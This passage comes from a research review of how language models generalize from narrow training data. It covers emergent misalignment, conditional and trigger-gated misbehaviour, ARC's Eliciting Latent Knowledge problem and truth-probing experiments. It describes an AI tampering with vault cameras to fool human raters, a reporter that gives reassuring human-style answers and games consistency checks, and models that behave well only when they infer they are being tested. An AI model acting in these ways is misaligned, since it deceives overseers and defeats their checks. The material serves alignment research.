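This penalty also held back the medical behaviour, because it discouraged the model from departing from the original model's medical answers. The ordinary data left that behaviour intact and removed most of the general misalignment. Good answers on other topics are counterexamples to the broad rule, and a modest number of them were enough to make the model behave much as if it had learned the narrow rule.

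### Rules between narrow and broad

However, a model that passes this test may still not have learned the narrow rule. In *ContextLift* (2026), mixing in general safety data reduced misalignment on ordinary questions from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. Adding one sentence of medical context to the questions raised it to 58.2% in the medically trained model. Some of these questions may have become requests for medical advice, which a model that had learned the narrow rule would also answer badly. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three common countermeasures, including mixing in benign data. Models behaved well in standard tests and badly in contexts that resembled their original training data.

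The rule "behave badly when the conversation looks like the training data" fits both the medical examples and the good answers on other topics. Mixing ordinary data into the training set therefore rules out the unconditional broad rule but not this conditional one. Like quus, the conditional rule gives different behavior on either side of a boundary.

Models can even learn a condition that their data never required. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on harmful medical examples that contained a trigger. The data included no benign examples for contrast, so nothing in it showed that the trigger mattered. Yet the model gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of test questions with the trigger and to none without it. If the broad rule is easier to learn because it has no conditions, this model should have ignored the trigger. Anyone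 who explains the broad rule by its efficiency has to explain why restricting bad behaviour to prompts with a trigger is efficient, while restricting it to medicine is inefficient.

The form of the test questions also affects how broad the learned rule appears. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in Python code. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment spreads more readily when prompts share an underlying structure and when a prompt leaves more room for a coherent harmful answer. The model's pretraining data also affected how misaligned it later became.

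Researchers have disagreed about whether interleaving benign data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of this disagreement to the length of the test prompts. The standard questions are short, and longer versions gave substantially different measurements of misalignment in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The results also depended on the benign data. Sets of benign examples tended to work when they fell within a particular region of the model's internal activations, and rewriting examples to fall within that region made them more effective.

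*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models that have the same misalignment rate on the eight standard questions but misbehave in different ways. "Behave badly in general" is a useful label for what these models learn, but they don't all compute the same function.

### Explaining why the broad rule is easier

Saying that a model learned the broad rule because it was easier to learn explains nothing if "easier" only means that training usually produces that rule. One piece of evidence for stability is nearly circular in this way. Kaczér and colleagues note that a model trained with Soligo's penalty becomes broadly misaligned after only a little training without the penalty. This is further evidence that ordinary training favours the broad rule, but it doesn't explain why.

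The other measurements aren't circular, because they could have favoured the narrow rule. Soligo and colleagues could compare the two rules on loss, size of change and robustness only because they had forced the model to learn the narrow one, which it doesn't normally do. The broad rule's efficiency also suggests a mechanism for why the model learns it, since gradient descent tends to fit data with small changes. It is still unclear why the broad change has so much effect for its size.

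Pretraining may explain why the model learns the broad rule. Careless or malicious people often write that way about many subjects, so representing what kind of person wrote a text helps a model predict it. Representing someone who is harmful only about medicine helps less. In the terms of Goodman's riddle, pretraining would give the model a short word for "reckless" but none for "reckless about medicine and careful about everything else".

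Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a representation before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference between the model's activations under the two instructions gave a small set of directions for each of four unrelated subjects. These sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

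Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are better evidence for an explanation than a comparison of finished models, because the directions existed before fine-tuning.

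It doesn't fully explain the choice between the two rules. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the model didn't learn the narrow rule in place of the broad one. All the measurements come from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the directions may not come from pretraining alone. But Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model without that later training, which suggests that pretraining can be enough.

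Nadaf also found that the loss isn't flat along these directions. Its total curvature was about seven times that along random directions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that the broad solution is stable, because Soligo and colleagues tested how well a finished solution survives perturbation, whereas Nadaf measured how sharply the loss rises around the original model. High curvature could help explain the broad solution's efficiency, if a small step in these directions has a large effect on behaviour.

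Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. Runs that fitted the training data better were generally more misaligned. When one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another, it scored at most 1.5 points higher out of 100 for alignment on 320 harmful prompts. This supports the view that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow rule, although all the schedules may have led to much the same solution.

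Their other results suggest that some of the misalignment doesn't come from a learned rule about bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on the highest-rated chemistry answers from a public forum also caused broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the lowest-rated ones. Zhang and colleagues discuss the possibility that further training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training, which could make the model worse on many topics even if the new examples were good.

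A useful explanation should also predict when models will learn the broad rule. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which test questions would later receive misaligned answers. These predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation in scores. But different training sets produced different patterns in the same model, so the model's earlier state can't determine the outcome by itself.

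The difference between code and medicine is a harder test of the simplicity explanation. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on bad medical advice. Insecure code caused consistent misalignment in only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs where misalignment appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before it became detectable. Bad medical advice caused misalignment in all 12 models, on average only 38.6% of the way through training.

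Misalignment appeared late in the coding runs, so the broad rule is probably not always the most efficient way to fit the data. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical harm is closer in meaning to their test questions, many of which concern safety and harm. That could make the broad rule more useful for fitting the medical data, but it could also mean that medical misbehaviour is easier to detect with this test. Researchers could measure in advance how efficiently each rule fits each dataset, then check whether those measurements predict which models become misaligned. This would show how much of the difference between the medical and coding results efficiency explains.

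## The SmartVault reporter, which may learn the truth or what a person would say

Soligo and colleagues compared two rules by training models to follow each one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) attempted a similar comparison for a hypothetical system in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. One rule is to answer questions truthfully, and the other is to answer as a person would. They asked whether any training method could reliably produce the first.

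### The predictor and the reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates its locks and other machinery, because stopping a clever robber can take a sequence of actions too complicated for a person to plan. The main part of this system is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

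Some sequences produce good footage without protecting the diamond, for example by putting a picture in front of the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. People who see only the footage would approve. But the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that footage correctly, so its internal state contains information that the footage doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting this information out "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

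They propose attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. It receives the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and it returns an answer. The trainers can only use questions that people can answer reliably, so they let a weak AI whose actions people can follow run the vault. This AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that people notice. Training therefore covers only these easy cases, and not the hard cases, in which the full system follows complicated plans.

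To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, where the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. People reason with a different Bayes net. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. Two reporters then fit the training data:

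- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds one that contains a diamond.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | In training? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator |
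|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | yes | no | no |
| A robber takes it after clumsy tampering | yes | no | no |
| A robber takes it after flawless tampering | no | no | yes |

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even perfect labels therefore don't favor a system that reports the truth over one that reports what the questioner believes.

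Christiano and colleagues study this choice as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a coherent situation in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. One such situation defeats the method, even if the situation is unlikely.

### Better labels

The builder's first proposals add harder training cases. One person could operate the vault to fool a second person who is watching, then supply the correct label. This rules out a reporter that gives the watcher's answers. But a reporter could still draw the best conclusion it can from human concepts. It would catch any trick a person could invent but miss tricks that rely on physics people don't know.

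AI assistants could teach people more of that physics. The breaker replies that acquiring knowledge by training a predictor may take much less effort than doing science that people can follow, so human understanding might never catch up with a reasonable amount of effort. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but if that model had no variable for "diamond", as it might not, they couldn't use it to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues conclude that labels alone won't settle the matter, and turn to penalties on the reporter.

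### Penalising length

The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. This suggests favouring the translator by penalising complexity, perhaps through large weights. Training a separate reporter for each question could widen the gap in complexity, because a translator for one question needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs most of the human model.

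However, the human model fixes the simulator's length, whereas the translator can get longer as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits, and each layer of abstraction between the predictor's variables and ours adds 200,000 bits to the translator. If the predictor describes the world in terms of molecules, two layers down, the translator takes only 400,000 bits. If it uses something six layers down, the translator takes 1.2 million bits, and a simplicity prior favors the simulator.

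Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they describe objects by size and behaviour, such as "size 5, moves diagonally". The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only the behaviour, so its length grows more slowly. This assumes that the patterns don't compress well. If a short rule generated a large pattern, the translator could store the rule instead. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe mismatches between the two sets of concepts as one of the features that make the problem especially hard.

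### Penalising computation

The predictor has already worked out what happened to the diamond, so the translator only has to look up the result. The simulator has to use the human model to reason from the footage, which may take much longer. A penalty on computation might therefore favour the translator. This advantage could last as predictors grow, because a bigger predictor also does more of the work in advance.

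But looking up the result also gets slower. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to read many of them to answer one question. The simulator's work depends on how hard the reasoning in the human model is, and the training questions might not require hard enough reasoning. Some problems are practically impossible to solve by reasoning, such as recovering an encrypted message, but the translator might not be able to solve those either. To favour the translator, the training set would need questions that are slow to answer by human reasoning and quick to answer from the predictor's state.

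Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a training set, and they write that this counterexample offers "much more hope" than the earlier ones. They would also accept a partial success, in which the fastest reporter uses direct translation as one of its steps, because they might be able to extract that step and use it separately.

### Penalising reliance on late variables

A related proposal uses the fact that the predictor computes the footage last, after the events that cause it. The translator can answer from the earlier variables that describe the diamond, but the simulator needs the finished footage. The trainers could therefore penalize a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads.

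The breaker describes a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that a person will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will steal it. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it establishes that *either* the diamond is safe *or* a person will think so. This reporter can stop earlier than the translator, so the penalty favours it, but its answer is wrong if the theft goes ahead.

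### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

The translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and that test would produce nonsense on a predictor that used those variables for something else. The simulator reads only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage the same way. The trainers could penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

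Description length provides a justification for this penalty. A translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, so if we already know the human model, the same bits can help describe both the translator and the predictor. The predictor and translator together might then have a shorter description than the predictor and simulator, even if the translator alone takes longer to describe than the simulator.

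A simulator can get around this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and answering nonsensically unless it finds the expected one, so that it works with only that predictor. It has to store a description of the predictor, which adds little to its length if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor based on physics could have an enormous number of variables that all obey the same few laws, so the check would be short even though the translator would be long.

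### Penalising inconsistency

The last of the five penalties compares a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose repeatedly reading one location in the vault's memory helps corrupt the camera. When this pattern occurs, the predictor's variables imply a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance that the vault protects the diamond. People see no significance in the pattern and would put both chances at 1%. The diamond appears safe in the predicted footage about half the time.

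The simulator has to explain that footage in human terms. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so it reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one alone explains the footage. If the two events were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, without this negative correlation. The trainers could look for the unexplained correlation and penalise it.

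A dishonest reporter could respond by adjusting its answers until they pass the checks. To do so, it would have to find out where human expectations go wrong. It might find enough of those errors without running the whole predictor many times, by using a model only twice the size of the human one. This would take very little computation compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise the consistency checks would determine the truth by themselves. They also say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage in speed.

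The approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues examines why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The translator's answers will usually fit this expectation because the predictor's variables for the two times are connected, while the simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. A training method that could detect this difference might be hard to fool, but the researchers could not yet define a "reason" precisely enough to build one.

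### Labelling errors in bits

So far we have assumed that the labels are perfect. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, as they favour any model of human answers. We can use the two-part code from the coloured-digit experiments to calculate how much shorter the translator must be to make up for them.

Suppose there are 100,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 1% are wrong, and the simulator reproduces every mistake. The best the translator can do is give each of its answers a probability of 99%. The 99,000 correct labels then cost log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits each, and the 1,000 wrong ones cost log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.64 bits each. The average is

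0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.0808 bits per label,

which comes to about 8,080 bits in total. The simulator predicts every label with certainty and pays nothing. If L(T) and L(S) are the lengths of the translator and the simulator, the translator wins only if

L(T) + 8,080 < L(S).

The calculation assumes that training finds the reporter with the lowest total, that the translator cannot tell which labels are likely to be wrong, and that the simulator predicts all the mistakes. If all the mistakes fell within a recognisable 2% of the questions, the translator could express 50% confidence on those 2,000 questions and need only 2,000 bits, plus the bits needed to describe that group. If half of the mistakes were careless slips that no model of the person could predict, the simulator would need about 4,540 bits, and its advantage would shrink to about 3,540.

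Collecting more labels of the same quality puts the translator at a greater disadvantage. With a million labels, the penalty grows to about 80,800 bits, while the reporters' lengths stay the same. Better labels help the translator a lot. A translator 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator keeps its advantage with up to about 86 mistakes in 100,000 labels.

The trainers could also give length more weight by multiplying it by a number λ. The translator then beats the simulator if λ[L(S) − L(T)] is more than 8,080. But if λ is too large, the reporter with the lowest weighted total is a very short one that guesses at random, which uses one bit per label, or 100,000 bits. The translator beats guessing only if λL(T) is less than 91,920. Both conditions can hold only if the simulator is more than 8,080/91,920, or about 9%, longer than the translator. For a translator of 50,000 bits, that is about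 4,400 bits.

Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors more manageable than the choice between two reporters that fit perfect labels. If a training method favours the translator on perfect labels, it can tolerate a few mistakes. For example, if 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will usually leave no mistakes among them. They also suggest penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative, having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking or discarding the few labels that have an unusual influence on the reporter.

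### Whether translation is expensive

One reply is that the predictor may already use human concepts. If it has a variable for whether the diamond is in the room, the translator only has to point to it, and pointing to one of a trillion variables takes 40 bits. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is possible, but note that existing networks contain much that nobody can interpret, and that networks may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. Researchers have since used true and false statements to look for such variables in language models.

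The same argument can make the simulator short too. A predictor that has learned from footage of people probably models their beliefs, and pointing to "what the person watching will think" could also take about 40 bits. The two reporters would then be about equally long, and which one is selected would depend on a few labeling mistakes. Even if the simulator needed 40 bits more than the translator, three mistakes in 100,000 labels would add about 49 bits to the translator's total and cancel its advantage. So if the predictor already has the relevant human concepts, the translator can be short, but accurate labels matter even more.

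Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks, might help here. In such a simple case, researchers could work out which of the two variables represents the diamond by comparing how each relates to the rest of the network. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be much harder when a human concept corresponds to a complicated function of many variables, because many interpretations might look plausible.

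Another reply is that the worst case may never occur. The builder-breaker game isn't designed to measure how likely a failure is, so its counterexamples don't show that ordinary training usually produces a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say that simply training on questions people can answer may well work in practice. They study the worst case because a method that works up to roughly human level might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. In 2021, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

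They also say that if they had to handle a powerful system with little preparation, they would train many reporters, using different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails will probably give the reassuring answer a person would give, so one alarming answer should count for more than several reassuring ones.

### The 2022 prize proposals

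In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new training methods. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples already published, but it didn't have to solve the problem. ARC grouped most of the proposals into families and gave a counterexample for each. The table shows five of them:

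| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that depend on the predictor's state | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same | The simulator uses the state as a source of randomness and picks among stories that a person would find plausible |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers contain useful information | The reporter encodes information in details that the footage doesn't reveal, such as what is on the far side of the Moon |
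| Require small changes in the state to have small effects on answers | The simulator changes its answer abruptly when tampering becomes too quick for the camera to catch | The predictor might store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that should reverse an answer |
| Limit how many variables the reporter reads | The translator needs the variables about the diamond but not the footage | Sometimes fewer variables are enough to settle what a person will believe |
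| Compress the state before the reporter reads it | Compression could remove the details needed to predict a person's beliefs | The best compression might keep only what a person would believe |

Another family relied on gradual change. The trainers would start with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer questions, then improve it in small steps and penalise only the difference between each reporter and the previous one. Switching to simulation would require a large change at some step, while updating the translation might need only small ones. ARC compares this to the common view among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

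In the counterexample, the predictor starts to use a second, quite different model of the world alongside the first. The translator then needs a whole new part, even if the second model has little influence at first. If simulating a person is simpler than translating the second model, the result could be a mixture that answers truthfully when the information comes from the old model and repeats human beliefs when it comes from the new one.

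### A reporter that reasons for itself

According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the danger of a "human simulator" is that the reporter learns to reason from the footage by itself and ignores what the predictor has already worked out. Because it learned that reasoning from questions people can answer, it will lack the ability to answer harder ones, even if its objective is to answer correctly. The name might suggest that the reporter is trying to please people, but the paper rejects this reading. It argues that, with perfect labels, "work out the answer" is at least as simple an objective as "work out what a person would say", because the second adds a step.

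On this account, a reporter that resembles a person is only one of many that could go wrong. A reporter that does its own inference in some other way is closer to a shortcut than to a model of human answers. It relies on the footage, which is informative on easy cases but misleading after flawless tampering.

Labelling errors affect these two kinds of bad reporter differently. A reporter that reasons correctly for itself on every easy question doesn't reproduce the labeller's mistakes, so, like the translator, it needs 8,080 bits to account for them. Removing the mistakes would remove the human simulator's advantage but wouldn't help the translator against a reporter that reasons for itself. Training would still have to favour a reporter that uses the predictor's work, which is the purpose of the penalties on computation.

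### From penalties to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued to pursue the idea of examining reasons in its later research. It described the problem addressed in its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and a formal version could help define what counts as a reason. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes how a visitor struggled to see how to turn ELK into experiments on current models, and reports that ARC had since reorganised its work around the "matching sampling principle". Roughly, the principle is that analysing how a network works should predict its behaviour at least as well as running it on many examples, for the same amount of computation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits the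 principle with producing many concrete technical problems.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes ARC's current plan. Researchers would find a mechanistic explanation of why a network does well in training, use it to predict how the network will behave elsewhere, and train against any bad behaviour they predict. This could distinguish two rules that give the same answers on easy cases, because each rule would have a different explanation. For instance, the explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it has inferred that it is in training.

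The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano considers it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time.

Simplicity also comes up in deciding which facts can be left unexplained, a problem that David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some facts, such as "Obama" often following "Barack", have no deeper explanation. But if we also accept without explanation that "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to", we could miss a model that behaves well only in training.

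In a 2026 reply, ARC says that an explanation may assume only facts about the outside data, must account for everything the network computes from them, and is better if the facts it assumes are simpler. The fact about "Barack" is very short, but the fact about good behaviour is about as complicated as the model, because stating it as a fact about the data requires describing the model.

That reply depends on the language in which we measure length, much as the comparison between green and grue does. Anyone explaining a model already has a copy of it, and in a language with a short name for that model, the fact about good behaviour is also short. ARC's argument therefore needs a rule against referring to the model when stating facts about the data. ARC thinks the separation between facts about the data and the model's computations is clear in principle, but says that making it still requires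 real work. It plans to test this only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

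## Easy true-or-false statements and the feature a language model takes from them

Researchers can study a choice like the one in the imaginary SmartVault example by training real language models on easy questions and checking which rule their answers to hard questions follow.

### Accuracy on harder questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, the 2024 study in which easy data recovered 70–100% of the benefit of hard data, compares three accuracies on the same hard questions:

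gap recovered = (trained on easy − no training) / (trained on hard − no training).

If a model gets 60% with no training, 80% after hard examples and 77% after easy ones, the easy examples recover 85% of the gap. One set of experiments used only eight or ten training examples, placed in the prompt. That is too few to teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge it already has. They suggest that easy examples may lead the model to answer from an internal representation of truth that works at any difficulty. The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science and mathematics, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

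Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They rated the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. They sorted each dataset into ten levels, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Most of the improvement was on neighbouring levels. It shrank as the gap widened, and some models ended up less accurate than before fine-tuning.

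The two studies define "hard" differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found had little relation to difficulty for models. Human difficulty matters more when reliable labels are lacking. A model may also lack the knowledge to answer a question that most models get wrong, so its failure doesn't show that it learned a wrong rule. The models in the 2025 study had already been trained to follow instructions, so easy examples may have added less.

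But training on examples that people find easy doesn't guarantee good transfer either. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles improved their performance on puzzles overall but not on the hardest ones.

To tell which rule a model has learned, researchers also need test questions on which the intended rule and its rivals disagree.

### A probe trained on "larger than"

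Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built such tests. Many of their methods use a linear probe, which reads a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes from a text. The probe is a direction w in the space of these lists. To score a claim, the researchers append "True" to it in one copy and "False" in another, record the activations h₁ and h₀, and compute

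truth score = w · (h₁ − h₀),

after subtracting the average activations for each ending. Training changes only w, leaving the language model as it was.

One probe was trained on labelled statements that one number is larger than another. Nobody disputes these labels, but several rules fit them. The probe might learn to detect whether a statement is true, whether the larger number comes first, or whether a typical person would agree with the statement. If the model gets all the comparisons right, the probe could also learn to detect whether the model is about to answer "True".

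The hard cases included school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The probe had to say which solution was better. The researchers then added a feature to one solution, chosen at random so that it carried no information about correctness. The table shows the effect on most of the methods they tested:

| Added feature | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt endorses the solution's answer | fell by more than 10 percentage points |
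| Extra punctuation | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | within 2 points |

Endorsement reduced the accuracy of every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons. In a preliminary test, adding other sets of simple true and false statements to that probe's training data made little difference.

In another test, the question in the prompt was whether a politician's statement was factually correct. The dataset also labelled each statement's political leaning, which was unrelated to its accuracy. Almost every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. When the question was about leaning instead, every method gave answers that matched leaning.

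The other methods were mostly unsupervised, meaning that they used unlabelled examples of the hard task. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives the "True" and "False" copies of a claim confident, opposite scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between the copies vary most. Bootstrapped prompting repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. The table separates these methods from the easy-trained probe, using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing):

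| Test | Easy-trained probe | Unsupervised methods |
|---|---|---|
| Is a political statement factually correct? | followed political leaning | followed political leaning, except ensembles of PCA probes |
| Is a comment sexually explicit? | matched toxicity about as well or better | the same, except bootstrapped prompting |
| Are these computer commands malicious? (70-billion-parameter model) | 0.87 | at most 0.75 when at least 99% of training examples were safe |
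| The same question (8-billion-parameter model) | 0.67 | up to 0.75 with balanced training examples |

One clear advantage of the easy-trained probe is that its training labels don't depend on the mix of examples in the hard task. On the larger model, this made the probe the best method for finding malicious commands when nearly all the available examples were safe. But it was no better at ignoring political leaning.

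Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores. All the easy-trained and unsupervised methods instead scored them about as confidently as the mathematics.

Unsupervised methods might follow the professor's endorsement instead of the truth. If the professor agrees with a claim, the professor disagrees with its denial, so endorsement satisfies the CCS objective as well as truth does. For PCA, suppose that correctness shifts the activations by ±1 unit along one direction and endorsement shifts them by ±2 units along a perpendicular direction. The variances are 1 and 4, so PCA selects the endorsement direction.

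The easy-trained probe is more puzzling because no professor appears in the number comparisons, so they give the probe no reason to use a professor's endorsement or to ignore it. An endorsement will still affect the score if it shifts the activations partly along the direction the probe has learned. The probe may be detecting whether the model is about to accept a claim, which a professor's opinion could influence. The model showed the same weaknesses when prompted directly, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

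### Combining many probes

Canavan and colleagues hoped that among many directions, at least one would track the truth. They took the first 128 or 256 components from PCA, or the same number of random directions, and combined their scores in two ways. One was a vote in which the researchers reversed any probe that disagreed with the ensemble on more than half of the examples. The other gave each probe a weight based on the number comparisons, proportional to

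e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1).

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy data therefore gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. But two probes that both rank the easy statements perfectly get equal weight, even if one tracks truth on the hard task and the other tracks endorsement. Easy data has the same limit under Bayes' rule.

Only the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers about political statements that followed factual accuracy at least as closely as political leaning. They weren't reliable elsewhere. In the mixture of mathematics and opinions, for example, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy data was worse than some other methods at separating correct from incorrect mathematics. Training a single probe on both the CCS objective and the easy labels didn't solve the problem either. The PCA ensembles, unlike ensembles trained to disagree, combine directions found without regard to how they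 differ on hard cases.

### Probes that found the truth

In other experiments, probes trained on easy cases did find the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In an addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could fit the training data by tracking either one. These two possibilities resemble the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the wrong rule here predicts the model's output instead of a person's answer.

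Across the datasets, a probe that followed Bob's answers would have had an average AUROC of 0.53 on these questions, while one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions recovered 75% of this gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. Its output generally still matched the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's.

In the addition task, this could be because the model has to work out the true sum before it can apply Bob's rule. That doesn't explain all the tasks. In one, the model had to say whether one sentence implied another, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never". The best probe still recovered 86% of the gap.

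Adding unlabelled hard examples made the unsupervised methods worse. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to the full dataset, which included Bob's contexts. Recovery with a PCA-based method fell from 54% to 36%. Statements in the full dataset differed in more ways, which may have led these methods to pick out features other than truth.

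These results don't contradict those of Canavan and colleagues. Each quirky model had been fine-tuned to give correct answers to the kind of question the probe was tested on, which probably made correctness easier to find. Canavan and colleagues used a model without this fine-tuning, and they trained the probe on number comparisons and tested it on quite different tasks.

The result also depends on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward in a 32-layer model, these probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that detected whether the city and country belong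 together would behave this way. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements also worked on the negated ones.

Even the later probes had trouble when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, whereas one trained on five cities scored 0.82. With two cities, the model can check each one separately instead of counting, which doesn't work with five. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did much worse with two or three. Poulis and colleagues found that true and false statements were much more mixed together on the harder tasks, so the model may not represent truth along any single direction in these cases.

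In other cases a suitable direction exists, but a narrow training set doesn't lead to it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model goes along with what the user thinks. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

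### Copying a weak supervisor

The easy labels discussed so far have been correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) examined what a capable model learns from faulty ones. Researchers at OpenAI had small models label questions, fine-tuned larger models on those labels, and measured how much of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the larger model's full ability the larger model recovered. On language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. On predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, models recovered only about 10%.

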